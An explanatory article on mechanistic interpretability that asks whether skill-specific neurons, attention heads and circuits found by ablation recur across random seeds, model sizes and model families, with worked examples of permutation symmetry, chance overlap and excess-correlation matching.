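# Do skill-specific units recur across random seeds, model sizes and model families?

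## What it means for a unit to recur in another model

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. Nearly all are transformers, which have many thousands of small parts. Training determines what each part does, and some parts end up mattering much more for one skill than for others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks that covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they disabled the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to contribute most and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

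Results like this suggest that a skill can be removed from a model by finding its units and switching them off. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, use the term skill unlearning for the general aim of removing one skill, such as Python coding, while keeping the rest. An earlier attempt, *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), pruned neurons in 50 steps from models in the OPT, Galactica, Pythia and Roberta families to remove coding ability. Suppose this work produces a list of neurons for one model, and then the developer retrains the model or releases a larger one, or a competitor's model replaces it. Whether the list is still useful depends on what "the same unit" could mean in two different networks.

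### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the text. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, this vector is a list of 768 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. All communication between layers goes through it.

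Two kinds of layer alternate. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer) works on one token's vector $x$ at a time:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w^{\text{out}}_j + b^{\text{out}}, \qquad a_j = \sigma(w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron, with input weights $w^{\text{in}}_j$, a bias $b_j$ that works as a threshold, and output weights $w^{\text{out}}_j$. The function $\sigma$ passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to about zero. The result, $a_j$, is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of $w^{\text{out}}_j$ is added to the residual stream. Many newer models add a gate, which gives each neuron two sets of input weights but still a single activation, $\sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$.

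Attention layers move information between tokens. Each consists of several heads working in parallel, and the output of one head at token $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head gives at token $i$ to token $j$. The shares add up to one. The matrix $W_V$ determines what the head picks up from the other tokens, and $W_O$ determines how that enters the stream.

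### Skill-specific units and ablation

The term "skill neuron" comes from *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022), where it meant a neuron whose activation predicts the right label for a task's inputs. Predicting the label is weaker evidence than a drop in performance when the unit is switched off, so most researchers also ablate the unit, which means switching it off and measuring what the model loses. They can do this by setting the activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on a slightly different problem. Han and colleagues used the third method, for example replacing activations from 86 + 15 with those from 86 + 16, and got similar results with the other two.

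Ablating a very small set of units can cause a large loss in performance. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), one ablation of 1,008 Java-specific neurons, 0.074% of the total, cut performance at generating Java code by 44.4%. But a drop alone does not show that a unit is skill-specific. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds two criteria: the same units should turn up across individual examples of the task (consistency), and they should differ from the units for unrelated tasks (specificity). The whole heads and MLP blocks it tested were consistent, and ablating them did more harm than ablating a random set of matched size. However, they were not specific, because largely the same MLP blocks turned up for every task. A block that every task needs will probably recur in another model too, but its recurrence would not show where a particular skill is located.

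Neurons are finer-grained units, but a single neuron can still respond to more than one kind of input. Li and colleagues found that neuron 693 in layer 17 of Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, responds to both programming keywords and numerals. They concluded that simply pruning such neurons harms the model's other abilities.

### Why a neuron's number does not carry over

Lists of skill neurons give each neuron's address, such as "layer 17, neuron 693". A layer with two neurons is enough to show the problem with using these addresses in another model. To keep the arithmetic easy, the example leaves out the final bias and uses the input $x = (2, 1)$ and a $\sigma$ that keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

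| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Output weights | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −1 | (3, −1) | 2 | (6, −2) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 0 | (1, 2) | 3 | (3, 6) |

When $x = (2, 1)$, the layer's output is (6, −2) + (3, 6) = (9, 4). Swapping the two rows, so that each neuron's input weights, bias and output weights move together, gives (3, 6) + (6, −2), which is again (9, 4). When $x = (0, 3)$, the neuron with input weights (1, 1) adds (6, −2) and the other adds nothing, in either order. The two layers give the same output for every input. But ablating neuron 1 when $x = (2, 1)$ leaves an output of (3, 6) in the original and (6, −2) in the swapped copy.

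The same holds at any width, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general statement. A layer of 3,072 neurons, the width in GPT-2 small, has 3,072! equivalent orderings, a number with 9,382 digits. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and adds that only the random seed determines which of the equivalent versions a training run reaches. The starting weights are random and training favours no position, so a neuron for some skill is as likely to end up at number 12 as at number 2,900.

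Attention heads can also be reordered without changing what a model computes. Li and Shen (2026) show in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that reordering a layer's heads, each with all its matrices, only reorders the terms of a sum. They also explain that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that connects to it gives a model with identical behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues had noted earlier. After such a rotation, a neuron's weights look entirely different, but its activations on any given text stay the same. Raw weights are therefore a poor basis for recognising a neuron in another model, and activations on shared text are a better one.

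The argument applies only to swaps within a layer, since exchanging a neuron in layer 3 with one in layer 9 would generally change what the model computes. A neuron's index within its layer is therefore arbitrary, but only measurement can show whether a skill's units recur at a similar depth.

Neuron numbers also keep their meaning when two models share starting weights, because fine-tuning continues training a finished model and does not reorder its neurons. *Flash Interpretability* (2025) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with its fine-tuned Instruct version, recording the token each neuron was most strongly associated with. Neurons with the same number had the same token in 75.4% of cases. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) compared lists of neurons specific to kinds of instruction before and after fine-tuning in the LLaMA-7B series. It found Jaccard overlaps (the number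 of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists) of 0.56 to 0.62. If the lists are equally long, roughly three quarters of the neurons on each appeared on both.

### How much overlap chance alone produces

Any two lists from the same range of numbers will share a few entries by accident. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, 98,304 in all. Take the top 1% for some skill, 983 neurons, in each of two separately trained copies. If the numbering is unrelated, every neuron on one list has a 1% chance of being on the other, and the expected overlap is

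$$\frac{983 \times 983}{98{,}304} \approx 9.8$$

or about 10 neurons. The exact probabilities follow the hypergeometric distribution, which Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, use for the chance overlap of circuits, small sets of connected units that carry out a task. With lists of $n$ and $K$ entries out of $N$, the probability of exactly $k$ shared entries is

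$$p(k) = \binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

In the example the standard deviation is about 3, so an overlap anywhere from 4 to 16 is unremarkable.

This baseline is too low if both lists are concentrated in the same layers. That is a realistic concern because Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four of their domains mostly in the middle and late layers. Suppose all 983 neurons on each list lie in the same four layers, which hold 16,384 neurons. Chance overlap is then 59. A researcher who compared that figure with the baseline of 10 would see a sixfold excess, even though only the neurons' depth had recurred.

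For very short lists, by contrast, even a few shared neurons can be far more than chance would produce. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) compared neurons linked to false answers in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical model that Google developed from Gemma 3. The two lists shared 3 neurons from a pool of 348,160, with a Jaccard overlap of 0.231 and a probability under chance of about 4 in 10 trillion. The neuron numbering had clearly carried over to MedGemma, but with only 3 of 13 distinct neurons in common, one model's list was a poor guide to the other's. Part of the mismatch arose because the lists came from different sets of questions. Within Gemma 3 4B alone, lists from those same two question sets shared only 4 neurons.

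### Senses of "the same"

Since units can't be matched across models by their numbers, a claim that a unit recurs needs another basis. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels at which two networks can agree. At the functional level, they give the same outputs for the same inputs. At the algorithmic level, they also reach those outputs by the same steps; two transformers that both sort strings correctly might use the same sorting method or different ones. At the representational level, they encode the same information, such as a token's position in the text. At the implementation level, individual components do the same specialised work, as when each network has a neuron that responds to French.

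Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next. Two models can be equally good at arithmetic but use different algorithms, and Gurnee and colleagues cite work on small networks that found several algorithms for one task. The same algorithm can also be implemented by different components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier research that tracked circuits in Pythia models during training and found that the algorithm stayed the same while individual components changed. Removing a skill by ablation requires agreement at the implementation level, because there has to be a component to switch off. Equal test scores are the weakest evidence of this agreement, although they are the easiest to check.

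Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, divides the question differently. He starts from components and lists five axes along which a component in one model can correspond to one in another.

| Axis | What the two models have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job, wherever it sits | Successor heads, which map an item to the next in its series (Monday to Tuesday), occur in several model families |
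| Developmental | The point in training at which the component appears | Heads for some function emerge after 2 billion tokens of training in every model |
| Positional | The layer, counted absolutely or as a share of total depth | Heads for some function sit halfway up every model |
| Relational | The component's links to other components | An induction head works together with a previous-token head |
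| Configurational | A region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Heads for some function have weights in the same region in every model |

Trott's best example of a recurring unit is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and always as part of the same two-part circuit. Other components match in fewer ways. Across random seeds of Pythia, Trott found that heads attending to the immediately preceding token appeared at consistent points in training but at much less consistent locations in the model.

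He treats agreement on the functional axis as the minimum for calling two components the same, which seems right. The other axes differ in how useful they are to someone who wants to remove a skill. Positional agreement would narrow the search in a new model to a few layers. Relational agreement would let a researcher who had found one part of a circuit look for its partner. Developmental agreement helps only if the developer has released snapshots from training, and most developers have not.

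Units can also match in function to different degrees. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* identified Python-specific neurons separately in two models. Ablating them cut JavaScript performance by 77.6% in Llama-3.1-8B but had a negligible effect on it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the two sets were not interchangeable even though both were labelled "Python-specific". The conclusion can also depend on the method. According to *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), whether two saved versions of a model "share a circuit" can depend on which kind of graph the researcher extracts and at what level the graphs are compared, even when the models and the benchmark stay the same.

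### From small changes to large ones

Two models can differ slightly or in almost every respect, so the evidence is easier to judge when ordered by how much the models differ. Further fine-tuning is the smallest change, because each neuron keeps its index and the two models share most of their training history.

Retraining a model with a new random seed keeps the design and training data the same, but a unit's number no longer identifies its counterpart in the other model. Gurnee and colleagues assume this is the smallest change between separately trained models, and chose it to get a rough bound on how much similarity to expect under larger changes. By their measure, only 1–5% of neurons recur across seeds.

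Models of different sizes have different numbers of units, so their units cannot all be matched one to one. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons and GPT-2 medium has 98,304, so at least 61,440 neurons in the larger model have no partner of their own in the smaller one. The two models also start training from different random weights, so any mismatch caused by a change of seed can occur between them too.

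Models from different families can differ in training text, activation function, how they encode word order and how they split text into tokens, all at once. Gurnee and colleagues note that two neurons' activations are hard to compare token by token when the models split the same sentence in different places. Neurons also can't be matched by their position in the model, even when two models have the same shape. Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small both have 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, but neuron 500 in a layer of one would be no more related to neuron 500 in the same layer of the other than to any other neuron in that layer.

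## How skill units are found, and how much the result varies within one model

To compare a skill's units in two models, a researcher first has to find them in each one. Even within a single model, different example prompts or a different scoring method can produce a noticeably different list of units. When that happens, part of any mismatch between two models comes from how the units were found.

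### Neurons that predict the answer

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* searched RoBERTa-base for neurons tied to seven classification tasks. RoBERTa-base is a 12-layer model that fills in hidden words instead of writing text from left to right. One of the tasks used SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative.

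They began with prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task without changing its weights. It places a few extra vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the input, where word vectors would normally go. Training adjusts only these vectors, until the model fills the hidden position with a word that stands for the right label. The researchers then recorded each neuron's activation at the soft prompts. For neuron $N$ and soft prompt $p$, the average activation over the training sentences serves as a baseline:

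$$a_{\text{bsl}}(N, p) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{train}}} a(N, p, x)$$

An activation above the baseline counts as a vote for "positive", and anything else as a vote for "negative". $\mathrm{Acc}(N, p)$ is the share of sentences in a separate development set on which the vote is right. A neuron that is almost always wrong is as informative as one that is almost always right, so the predictivity score treats them alike:

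$$\mathrm{Pred}(N, p) = \max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(N, p),\; 1 - \mathrm{Acc}(N, p)\big)$$

A neuron with 8% accuracy therefore scores 92%, and one that votes at random scores about 50%. The researchers repeated the prompt tuning five times, which gave five groups of soft prompts $P_1, \dots, P_5$. They took each neuron's best soft prompt in every group and averaged the results:

$$\mathrm{Pred}(N) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \max_{p \in P_k} \mathrm{Pred}(N, p)$$

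The neurons with the highest averages are the skill neurons. On SST-2, the best one predicted the label with 91.6% accuracy, against 91.8% for the whole prompt-tuned model. Its score is slightly inflated because it is the best of roughly 37,000 neurons, measured on the same data used to rank them, but it is still striking for one neuron. The gap was larger on TweetEval, a set of tweets with more than two possible labels, where a simple classifier using only the top neurons reached 56.0%, against 70.0% for the full model.

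To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers added random noise (with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1) to their activations, starting with the most predictive neurons. Accuracy on TweetEval fell much faster than when they added noise to neurons in random order. It also fell faster with rankings from SST-2 and IMDB, two other sentiment datasets, than with rankings from unrelated tasks. The other six tasks gave similar results.

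The five trials used the same RoBERTa-base weights and differed only in the starting values of the soft prompts and the order of the training data. The researchers ran them to check that skill neurons were not a product of chance, and concluded that they emerge stably. This stability shows that a neuron's score does not depend on one particular set of prompts, but it is not evidence about whether a retrained RoBERTa would contain a similar neuron.

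The neurons seem to come from the model's original training, which a new training run would replace. Even with random soft prompts, the top neurons predicted labels much better than guessing. They also mattered when the researchers adapted the model by two other methods that leave neuron weights unchanged.

The result also depends on where activations are measured. When the researchers used activations on the ordinary words of the input, as earlier methods had, they found hardly any highly predictive neurons in the same model.

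### The units behind individual examples

Predictivity is an average over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the model relies on the same neurons for each sentence. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested this directly. The six tasks were:

- two-digit addition
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- indirect object identification (IOI), where the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names
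- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt
- the easy set of ARC, a collection of school science questions
- the challenge set of ARC

The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

For each task, the researchers took 1,000 examples and paired every prompt $x$ with a corrupted prompt $x'$ that looks similar but has a different answer, such as another sum. The most direct way to score a unit is to swap in its activation from the other prompt and rerun the model. With more than 200,000 neurons per model this takes too long, so they used two approximations. One was EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which scores unit $c$ as

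$$\text{score}(c) = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big) \cdot \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=0}^{4} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c}\right|_{z_k}$$

Here $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, and the points $z_k$ lie on a straight line between the two prompts' embeddings. The score is roughly the change in the unit's activation between the two prompts, multiplied by how much $L$ depends on that activation. The other approximation, RelP (relevance patching), uses a similar product but computes the dependence with different rules, in a single backward pass.

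The 10% of units with the highest scores on example $i$ form that example's circuit, $C_i$. A unit enters the task circuit $S$ if it appears in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits. Reuse, the measure of consistency across inputs, is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

The researchers ran the whole procedure with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units (234 to 1,188 per model), and again with single MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208 per model). Median reuse for heads and blocks was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, compared with 3.9% and 4.5% for neurons.

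A reuse of 4% is still far above chance. If each example drew 10% of the neurons at random, practically none would appear in half of the 1,000 examples, and reuse would be close to zero. But at 4%, most of each example's circuit is unshared. In Llama 3.2 3B, an example's circuit has about 22,900 neurons, and at the median rate only around 900 would belong to the task circuit. When the researchers required a neuron to appear in 85% of examples instead of half, reuse fell to almost nothing.

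The high figure for heads and blocks is also less impressive than it looks, at least for some models. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, and each example's circuit has 24 units. With EAP-IG, nearly all of those 24 were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so the circuits would have overlapped heavily whichever examples or tasks the researchers used.

### Ablating a task's own units and another task's

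Consistency would be of little use if the shared units did nothing for the task. The researchers therefore set the task circuit's activations to zero, measured accuracy on 200 new examples, and compared the result with ablating an equally large random set of the same kinds of unit. They call the difference necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set off}) - \text{acc}(S\text{ off})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing off})}$$

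Specificity needs a comparison between tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is off. The specificity gap is the loss from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating each of the other five:

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If addition loses 90 points without its own neurons and an average of 30 without another task's neurons, the gap is 60 points. A gap near zero means that removing another task's neurons hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own.

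| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Neurons are therefore specific but not consistent, the reverse of heads and blocks. The pattern held when the researchers replaced activations with their average instead of zero. The gaps for neurons rose to 36.1 and 30.7 points, while those for heads and blocks stayed small, at 1.6 and 6.9.

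The overlap between tasks explains much of this. The neuron circuits for any two tasks shared almost no neurons, except those for the two sets of ARC questions. By contrast, the six EAP-IG circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.2 3B all shared 17 units. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half the model's total, and three were attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, which carries no information about the task.

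Units found in only one of two tasks' circuits were mostly no more task-specific. The exception was addition, where ablating the heads and blocks found only in its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Neurons can have a necessity of about 0.5 even with 4% reuse. The few neurons that most examples share evidently matter a great deal, and ablating them can damage a skill even though the model uses mostly other neurons on any one example. This is compatible with the results of Han and colleagues, who caused targeted damage by ablating only 0.1% of neurons.

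It does not work for every skill, though. Ablating the shared neurons left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Ablation also had little effect on logical expressions, but that result is harder to interpret because some of the models were barely better than guessing before ablation.

These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters and from tasks with short answers. Larger models may have enough capacity for circuits that are both consistent and specific, and findings from two-digit addition may not apply to code generation or multi-step reasoning.

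### Learned features as an alternative to neurons

Reuse may be low because neurons, which can respond to several kinds of input, are the wrong unit. A skill might have a stable set of parts that don't correspond to individual neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover such parts. Each is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary.

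*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its experiments on Gemma 2 2B with 425,984 features from publicly available sparse autoencoders. Mean reuse with EAP-IG was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% on every task for heads and blocks. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, so the two were about equally specific. The feature lists were much shorter, averaging 226 features per task against 2,242 neurons. A dictionary four times as large did not improve consistency on the three tasks tested.

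In this experiment, most IOI examples shared a set of 256 features, and ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which reduces its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. The researchers concluded that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that pick out the name vary between examples. If they are right, ablating the features on a fixed list would not remove the skill, whatever the list, even in the model it came from.

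### A much higher figure for overlap

Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, report far more overlap between sets of neurons selected for the same task. They wanted to run language models on a device with 8 GB of memory by loading only some of the neurons. They ranked the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.2 3B by the size of their activations and kept the top 40%. They did this for ten separate batches of ten prompts from each of three tasks (question answering, summarisation and translation). Average overlap within a task ranged from 58.6% to 69.5%.

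To interpret this, one needs to know how much two random sets would overlap. Two random selections of 40% have 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of all neurons in common. As a share of one set, that is

$$\frac{0.16}{0.40} = 40\%$$

and as a Jaccard overlap, which divides by all the neurons in either set, it is

$$\frac{0.16}{0.40 + 0.40 - 0.16} = \frac{0.16}{0.64} = 25\%$$

Kabakibo and colleagues do not define "overlap", so it is unclear which baseline applies. The within-task figures are above chance on either measure, but the paper gives two very different results for overlap between tasks. It presents one, 68–72%, as evidence of a general core of neurons that every task uses, and the other, 24–26%, as evidence that each task has its own neurons.

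If 24–26% is a Jaccard overlap, it is what chance would produce. If it is a share of one set, it is well below chance, which would require the tasks to use systematically different neurons. Neither reading fits the higher figure, since a 70% share corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of about 54%. Perhaps the lower figure covers only the neurons left after removing the common core, but the experiment's description includes no such step.

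The overlap between tasks (68–72%) is at least as high as the overlap within a task. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the between-task figure came from larger samples (100 prompts per task), which should reduce noise. Still, the experiment is better evidence for a general core than for task-specific neurons.

This doesn't really conflict with a reuse of 4%. A neuron can have large activations without affecting the answer, and one that is strongly active on all text will be in the top 40% for every task. Selecting 40% instead of 10% also raises the overlap expected by chance, and pooling ten prompts smooths out differences between single examples. The active neurons clearly matter. In one comparison on a question-answering dataset, loading the highest-ranked 70% of neurons gave 11.6% exact matches, compared with 0.26% for a random 70%. But this is evidence about which neurons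 a model needs to work at all, and removing one skill requires a narrower selection.

### Variation that comes from the search

The search method adds to any variation that comes from the model using different neurons for 47 + 63 than for 21 + 35. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applied two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For neurons, the two methods' lists for the same task overlapped by 0.16.

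*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers an explanation for some of this. The researchers used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, and has to produce D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control condition. The same rule solves the task in every band. They then ran ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the connections between heads and MLP blocks and removes each one that makes little difference to the output. Three runs in each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

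Even within one band, the runs produced different circuits. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, about 70% of the connections appeared in all three runs. In the largest, with 1.4 billion, only 21–27% did. Yet the circuits worked about as well on word sequences from another run as on their own, with average accuracy between 99.0% and 101.7% of the original. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

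The likely reason is redundancy. Suppose a signal can reach the output through either of two connections, A and B. If the algorithm tests A first, it removes A because the model does fine without it, and B then becomes essential. With slightly different wording, the order of importance may flip, so that the algorithm keeps A and removes B. The two circuits would then differ in structure even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

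To check whether these tests would miss a real difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The same procedure then found circuits that overlapped by 0.79 across repeated runs on one rule and by 0.21 between different rules. The parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

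That makes the copying result fairly convincing, within limits. Each run used newly drawn words, so the differences between runs reflect both the search and the text. The researchers think their evidence directly supports the claims that extraction is unstable and that several small circuits can do the same job. They are less sure that the model itself contains several independent pathways. They studied connections between whole heads and blocks without testing for specialisation inside them, so the 4% reuse of neurons could still reflect real differences between examples, and the IOI features suggest that it does, at least partly.

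Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, identify corrupted prompts as another source of variation. Researchers have to design these by hand, and different designs for the same task can lead to different circuits. Their alternative, spectral circuit analysis, ranks the units without corrupted prompts. It takes 100 examples of a task, each in five wordings, and computes how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. Averaging over the five wordings is meant to cancel out effects that depend on phrasing.

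The method then treats each layer's attention heads as one group and its MLP matrices as another. Within each group, a singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for 95% of the signal in the 100 averaged gradients. A unit's score is the product of two numbers:

$$I(u) = \text{cons}(\text{group}) \times \text{share}(u)$$

The first measures how closely the gradients of the group's examples agree in direction, and the second measures how much of the main directions falls on that unit's weights, adjusted for the unit's size.

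Zhang and colleagues also measured how much wording matters before any averaging. In GPT-2 small, they divided the typical distance between the gradients of two wordings of one example by the distance between the averaged gradients of two different examples. The ratio was 0.13 for one version of subject–verb agreement. It was 0.81 for a task about the colours of objects, so rephrasing a prompt changed the gradient almost as much as switching to another example. For the colour task, the results of a search that uses a single wording would depend a good deal on phrasing.

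On the six tasks in the main comparison, the new rankings were about as good as those from EAP-IG and related methods. For IOI, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to a set of 26 that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and EAP-IG did equally well. Nine heads in the first three layers helped with all 12 tasks, but a set of six heads in later layers improved the model's output only on IOI. This suggests that the near-zero specificity of heads and blocks in larger models is due in large part to the MLP blocks, and that some attention heads are better candidates for skill units.

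However, the work only partly addresses the consistency problem. The main experiments test whether the rankings identify heads that matter, but not whether two separate sets of wordings would produce the same ranking. They cover only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and the units are heads and whole MLP matrices, so they do not resolve the inconsistency of single neurons.

### The limit on comparisons between models

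If a researcher ran EAP-IG on one model and RelP on an exact copy of it, the two lists of neurons for a task would overlap by about 0.16, going by the average above. Someone who saw only the lists might wrongly conclude that the two models use mostly different neurons for the task.

Using one search method throughout removes that error, but not all others. In Pythia-1.4B, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found an average overlap of 0.37 between circuits from different word-frequency bands, close to the 0.39 between repeated runs on the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that their circuits differ. An overlap between two models should likewise be compared with the overlap between two searches of one model, using the same method and separate examples. The paper recommends running at least three searches per condition, or at least five for models with a billion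 or more parameters, and keeping the connections that most of the searches select. Finding its 75 circuits took about 736 hours of GPU time, even though the models were tiny by current standards.

The comparison also needs a lower reference point, which is the overlap between lists for unrelated tasks. Within a single model, this overlap was already 0.56 for heads and blocks under EAP-IG. Neurons suit the comparison better because unrelated tasks share almost none of them.

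Low reuse causes a different problem for neurons, because the task list covers so few of the neurons used in any single example. The list itself is stable, since a neuron that appears in 70% of 1,000 examples would almost certainly make the list again with another 1,000. But even if every neuron on one model's list had a perfect counterpart on another's, the match would typically account for only about 4% of the neurons that the search had selected for any single example. The other 96% could be organised quite differently in the two models. One way around this is to skip the lists at first and match all neurons by their activations on the same text, whether or not they matter for a particular skill.

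## Neurons across random seeds

Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across copies of GPT-2 that shared a design and training data but started from different random seeds. They ran the same text through every copy and looked for neurons whose activations rose and fell on the same tokens. Such a match is not evidence that either neuron matters for a skill.

### Correlation and excess correlation

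For neuron $i$ in model $a$ and neuron $j$ in model $m$, the measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation of their activations:

$$\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v^i - \mu_i)(v^j - \mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $v^i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s activations, one per token, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Suppose two neurons have activations (0, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0) on four tokens. Both average 1, so their deviations from the mean are (−1, −1, 3, −1) and (−1, 0, 2, −1). The token-by-token products of these deviations sum to 8, and dividing by $\sqrt{12 \times 6}$ gives a correlation of 0.94. Doubling all of one neuron's activations would not change the correlation, which is useful because the activations of separately trained neurons may differ in scale.

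The comparison correlates every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, regardless of layer. Two copies of GPT-2 medium have 98,304 neurons each, which makes about 9.7 billion correlations. For each neuron in model $a$, the comparison keeps only the highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$.

The highest of 98,304 correlations will usually be well above zero even if model $m$ has no real counterpart. This is mainly because many neurons share broad patterns, such as higher activations on computer code than on prose. Sampling error contributes little when there is enough text. Almost any mixture of neurons would show the same broad patterns, so Gurnee and colleagues used mixtures as a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in model $m$ by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. Each element of the rotated layer is a random mixture of all the neurons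 in the original layer. The rotated layer contains the same information, but its elements no longer correspond to neurons.

The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is its best match among real neurons minus its best match among the rotated elements, averaged over the comparison models $M$:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \big( r_{i,m} - \tilde{r}_{i,m} \big)$$

Here $r_{i,m}$ is neuron $i$'s highest correlation with any neuron in model $m$, and $\tilde{r}_{i,m}$ is its highest correlation with any rotated element. An excess near zero means no neuron in the other models resembles neuron $i$ more than a random blend of neurons does. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5.

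### A table worked by hand

Take two models with three neurons each. The correlations and the baseline values below are invented.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Best match | Best rotated match | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.05 | B2, 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| A2 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.20 | B2, 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| A3 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.17 | B1, 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

A3 has no good match. Its best match is B1, but a random blend of B's neurons matches it almost as well, so the excess is only 0.03. A1 and A2 both pass the threshold of 0.5, with B2 as their best match. They can share a match because the formula handles each row separately.

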